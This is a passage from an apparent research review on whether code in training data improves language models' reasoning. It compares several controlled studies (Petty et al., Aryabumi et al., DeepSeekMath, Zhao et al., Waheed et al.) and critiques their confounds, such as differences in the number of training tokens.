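Neither study compared a model trained on code with a model trained without it. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 from code-davinci-002, so all three models had the same code training. Liu and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that the later tuning had weakened the models' causal reasoning, an example of the alignment tax. Yet their abstract contrasts code-davinci-002 with "text-only" models.

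Their comparison does measure the effects of the tuning and the prompt separately, because they gave each model both kinds of prompt. The BLEU scores were as follows.

| Model | Prompt | Explaining an ending | Rewriting an ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | Code | 13.7 | 66.8 |
| code-davinci-002 | Text | 11.7 | 55.1 |
| text-davinci-002 | Code | 6.7 | 40.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | Text | 4.9 | 49.0 |

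On the first task, most of the difference between the best and worst scores remains when both models get text prompts, so most of it probably comes from the tuning. On the second task, code-davinci-002 with code prompts and text-davinci-002 with text prompts differ by 17.8 points, of which 6.1 come from the model and 11.7 from the prompt. Code prompts made text-davinci-002 worse at rewriting.

BLEU also gives higher scores to answers that are as brief as the reference. On 100 of the rewriting examples, GPT-4 scored 38.5, compared with 68.4 for code-davinci-002. Liu and colleagues attributed part of this gap to GPT-4's more detailed answers, and a wordier style may also have lowered the other tuned models' scores. The human ratings are better evidence that code-davinci-002's answers made more sense, but they are not enough to establish that code training was the reason. Two open models trained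 on code, CodeGen and StarCoder, did not match code-davinci-002 with the same prompts, which Liu and colleagues attributed to their much smaller size.

### Objects in boxes

A better test is to compare a base model with a copy trained further on code. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, compared three such pairs released by other developers: Llama 2 and Code Llama, DeepSeek and DeepSeek-Coder, and Gemma and CodeGemma. Two of the researchers had earlier found that GPT-3.5 could track objects as they moved between boxes but that GPT-3 apparently could not, and they suspected that code training made the difference.

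The test describes the contents of seven boxes and then lists up to 12 operations, such as moving a map from one box to another or replacing a car with a plane. The model has to state what each box contains at the end. If no operation affects a box, the model can copy its contents from the first description, so the researchers looked separately at boxes whose contents had changed.

On those boxes, code training clearly helped the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. It helped the smallest Llama 2 model and Gemma only a little, and outside the easiest cases neither did better than guessing among the objects mentioned in connection with a box. Further training on mathematics did not consistently help, although one of the mathematics datasets was only about a hundredth the size of Code Llama's code data. Instruction tuning helped the ordinary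 base models more reliably than it helped those trained on code. The best model, which had both code training and instruction tuning, answered correctly for 64.9% of the boxes that had changed.

These results are consistent with the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but they do not isolate the effect of code. Code Llama was trained on 500 billion more tokens than Llama 2, and DeepSeek-Coder's code training used 2 trillion tokens. The comparisons lack a third model trained on the same number of extra tokens of text, so some of the improvement could come from longer training.

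### Replacing text with code, or adding code to it

Researchers who train their own models can control the amount of data, but they have to choose whether to hold the total or the amount of text constant. If a text-only model trains on 132 billion tokens, replacing half of them with code keeps the total the same, but a lower score may be due to the missing text. Adding 132 billion tokens of code instead keeps all the text but doubles the training, so a higher score may be due to the extra training.

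Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, tested both replacing some of the text with code and adding code to the text. They trained 374-million-parameter models on each mixture five times, from different random starting points. Code made up as much as 90% of the data when it replaced text, and as much as half when it was added. They also trained text-only models on the larger totals to check whether more text would have worked just as well.

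In one test, models had to translate sentences into a logical notation, so that "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes something like eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = cake). The researchers fine-tuned each model on examples and then tested it on new combinations of familiar words and grammar. Accuracy generally rose with the share of code, whether code was added to the text or replaced some of it. In the part of the test where code made the most difference, accuracy trended up by about 8 points between no code and 50% code when code was added to the text. The models with code did better there than text-only models trained on the same total number of tokens, so longer training does not explain the gain. Multiple-choice arithmetic improved as well, especially with long numbers. When code replaced text, arithmetic scores peaked at 40% to 50% code and then tended to fall.

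The same models got worse at other tasks as the share of code rose. They made more mistakes when turning active sentences into passive ones, and they became less accurate on tasks involving general knowledge, the meanings of word parts and what a speaker implies. These losses also appeared when the amount of text stayed the same, so having less text cannot fully explain them.

Petty and colleagues also measured performance across BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, leaving out those about programming. When code replaced some of the text in the training data, a larger share of code made the changes in performance on multiple-choice tasks more uneven from task to task and significantly increased the largest gains. The average change was not significant, although the paper's discussion describes a general improvement.

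### How much code, and when

In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off with models of 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained six of the smaller models on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up between 0% and 100% of the data. Average performance on natural-language reasoning was best at 25% code, where it was 3.4% higher than with text alone in relative terms (a score of 50 would rise to 51.7). Performance held up until code reached 75% of the data, but with only code it was 18.3% below the text-only model. Performance on factual knowledge was 3.4% below the text-only model at 25% code and 31% below it at 75%.

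The order of training mattered more than these differences in the share of code. A model trained first on 200 billion tokens of code and then on 200 billion tokens of mostly text scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text. A model trained on equal amounts of text and code throughout scored 3.2% higher. But the model that started with code was about 14% worse than the text-only model on factual questions. Starting with an even mixture and then switching to mostly text avoided this loss, improving reasoning by 8.2% and knowledge by 4.1%. The larger models showed the same general trends.

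*At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* added about 50 gigabytes of Python to 100 gigabytes of mostly Chinese text. The resulting 2.6-billion-parameter model scored higher than a text-only model of the same size on analogies (36.1% vs. 32.2%) and slightly higher on legal questions (28.7% vs. 27.0%). Its score on science questions hardly changed. It also scored higher on a logic test (40.9% vs. 36.4%), but all the reported scores on that test are multiples of 1/22, so it probably had 22 questions and the gain may be one extra correct answer. The reading comprehension score fell from 15.3 to 8.7, and scores on two inference tests fell by one or two points. The paper nevertheless concludes that code improved reasoning with almost no harm to other tasks.

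The model with code was also trained on more data, about 42 billion tokens compared with about 26.5 billion for the text-only model. Petty and colleagues noted this difference and others in the networks' attention heads and training settings. The two models also used different vocabularies. The study's result on written reasoning steps is weaker than it first appears, because the steps raised both models' scores on analogies by about 37 points. The model with code kept its existing lead on analogies but didn't benefit more from the steps than the text-only model did.

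### Code before mathematics

The main evidence for the code hypothesis came from step-by-step mathematics. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the hypothesis more directly. They trained one copy of a general language model with 1.3 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens of code and another on 400 billion tokens of general text, then trained both on 150 billion tokens of mathematics. For comparison, they trained a third copy on the mathematics alone and a fourth on a mixture of the code and mathematics. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The last two columns are for solutions written as Python programs.

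| Training | GSM8K | MATH | GSM8K with Python | MATH with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 20.5 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 6.5 |
| General text, then mathematics | 19.1 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 6.7 |
| Code, then mathematics | 21.9 | 15.3 | 17.4 | 9.4 |
| Code and mathematics mixed | 17.6 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 13.5 |

Training on code before mathematics gave better results than training first on the same number of tokens of general text, but only by 2.8 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on MATH when the model wrote ordinary solutions. The advantage over training on mathematics alone was also small, given that it took 400 billion extra tokens. Code helped far more when the model could write programs to solve the problems, as in PAL.

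Mixing code and mathematics data in training gave the best results when the model could use Python and the worst when it couldn't. Shao and colleagues suggested that a model this small could not absorb both at once. Larger models might not have this problem, but the paper doesn't report testing them. The gains from training on code first were not limited to calculation, since after the mathematics training the model scored 36.2% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 33.1% without the code stage.

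### Pure code and explained code

Files on GitHub often contain comments that explain the program in English, and tutorials mix code with descriptions of a problem and its solution. The explanations might be why models trained on this material improve. Petty and colleagues speculated that pairing a program with a description of what it does might be important.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much larger scale in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*. They sorted about 10 trillion tokens into seven groups, separating pure code, mostly GitHub programs without their comments, from mixtures of code and explanation. They then trained models with and without the pure code. Both versions included the mixtures, and when the researchers left out the pure code, they replaced it with more data from the remaining groups to keep the total number of tokens the same.

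Training on pure code greatly improved programming performance but lowered overall performance on mathematics by 14.38%. The drop was largest on difficult problems and small on GSM8K. Scores also fell on the common-sense tests PIQA and HellaSwag. Zhao and colleagues concluded that mixtures of code, text and mathematics probably produced many of the reasoning gains that earlier studies had attributed to code.

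Removing pure code does not by itself support that conclusion. The model without pure code also trained on more mathematics, which filled part of the gap, and some of its advantage in mathematics may come from that extra training. The experiment shows that pure code helped less on these tasks than the data that replaced it, when the training data already contained plenty of explained code and mathematics. Pure code might still help a model trained only on ordinary prose, as GPT-3 mostly was.

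In a second experiment, the researchers kept the amount of mathematics constant but included more examples with clearly structured, multi-step reasoning. This substantially improved results on difficult mathematics and lowered programming scores by only about 1%. Code quality also matters. When Aryabumi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the code in a code-only model's training data with verified solutions to Python problems, the model's score on natural-language reasoning rose by 9%.

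### Damaging the code

In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which features of code matter by damaging them. They fine-tuned 14 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 120,000 programming instructions with answers, the same number of instructions in ordinary language, or an even mixture of the two. Training that included code gave the best result on 64% of natural-language tasks and on 86% of tasks in mathematics and in understanding code. They compared these three conditions with the models without fine-tuning, so two of the four conditions included code, and one of those two would have given the best result about half the time by chance.

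The researchers then rewrote the programs in many ways and ran 3,331 fine-tuning experiments in total. Changes to the code's form, such as removing all spaces and line breaks, generally lowered scores more than changes to its meaning, such as renaming variables, replacing keywords with nonsense words or attaching comments to the wrong lines. The difference was largest in mathematics and programming. Pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) and flowcharts also counted as changes to form, but outside code generation they often worked as well as real code. Numbered steps in plain English generally worked worst.

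Even fine-tuning on programs with absurd or misleading comments often gave results close to those from the original programs, so the models may have learned more from recurring layout patterns than from what each program did. These experiments involved only brief fine-tuning of pre-trained models, so they provide less evidence about what a model learns from billions of tokens of code during pre-training.

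### Why code might help

Of the proposed explanations for how code training might improve reasoning, practice in tracking changing values has the most direct support. After the lines "x = 5" and "x = x + 2", a model has to treat x as 7 to predict the rest of the program well. The box experiment tests a similar skill in ordinary language, and the models trained on code did better. This explanation would be much more convincing if a comparison also controlled for the number of training tokens.

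Liu and colleagues emphasised explicit conditions. A line beginning with "if" states what has to be true before a command runs, and "elif" adds an alternative. But a programmer chooses these conditions, and they need not match causes in the world. A program can print "umbrella" if the street is wet, although wet streets do not produce rain or umbrellas. Code could therefore teach a model how conditions work without teaching it which events cause which. The scrambled prompts showed that a trained model uses conditions, but not that it learned to do so from code. Replacing keywords such as "if" with nonsense words also did relatively little harm in the experiments by Waheed and colleagues.

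Another possible explanation, which Fu and colleagues reported, is that programs contain long dependencies. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* also points to the way data passes between variables. Neither work varied the length of the dependencies in the training data, so the idea remains untested.

The regular format of code is a simpler explanation for some gains. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) concerns small models that must write commands for other software in a strict format. Braces, colons and quotation marks are common in code but rare in prose, so a model trained mostly on code gives them a higher probability. Its training data also contains many examples of correctly matched brackets. This could explain why code-davinci-002 benefited so much from Python prompts.

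Format does not explain everything, however. Petty and colleagues found that training on more code generally made little difference to whether their models' logical notation had balanced brackets. The models improved because they more often put the right participant in the right role, such as by making the hedgehog the one who eats. All the models were fine-tuned on the notation, which may have removed any advantage in format that the models trained on code had at first.

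### Is there a controlled test of causal reasoning?

The controlled studies do not report causal reasoning separately in their main results. Aryabumi and colleagues average their reasoning score over 11 benchmarks, which would hide a change in any one of them. Liu and colleagues did use tasks about causes and counterfactuals, but all the OpenAI models they tested had been trained on code.

A few results come close to testing causal reasoning, but they are mixed. Code training helped models track the effects of moving an object between boxes, which is a simple intervention. But the description states every action and its result is obvious, so the model does not have to work out what causes what. Training on pure code lowered scores on PIQA, where a model has to judge which action would achieve a practical goal. In the experiments by Petty and colleagues, more code also lowered scores on a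 BigBench task about imaginary situations, such as whether the devil controls a soul that got lost in the post. Like a counterfactual, that question requires following the consequences of an invented event.

Most of the controlled experiments used models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and even GPT-3, which is far larger, failed the most demanding causal tests. The smaller models would probably be close to guessing on problems like the wine casks whether or not they were trained on code, so these experiments could not show whether code training helps a larger model solve such problems.
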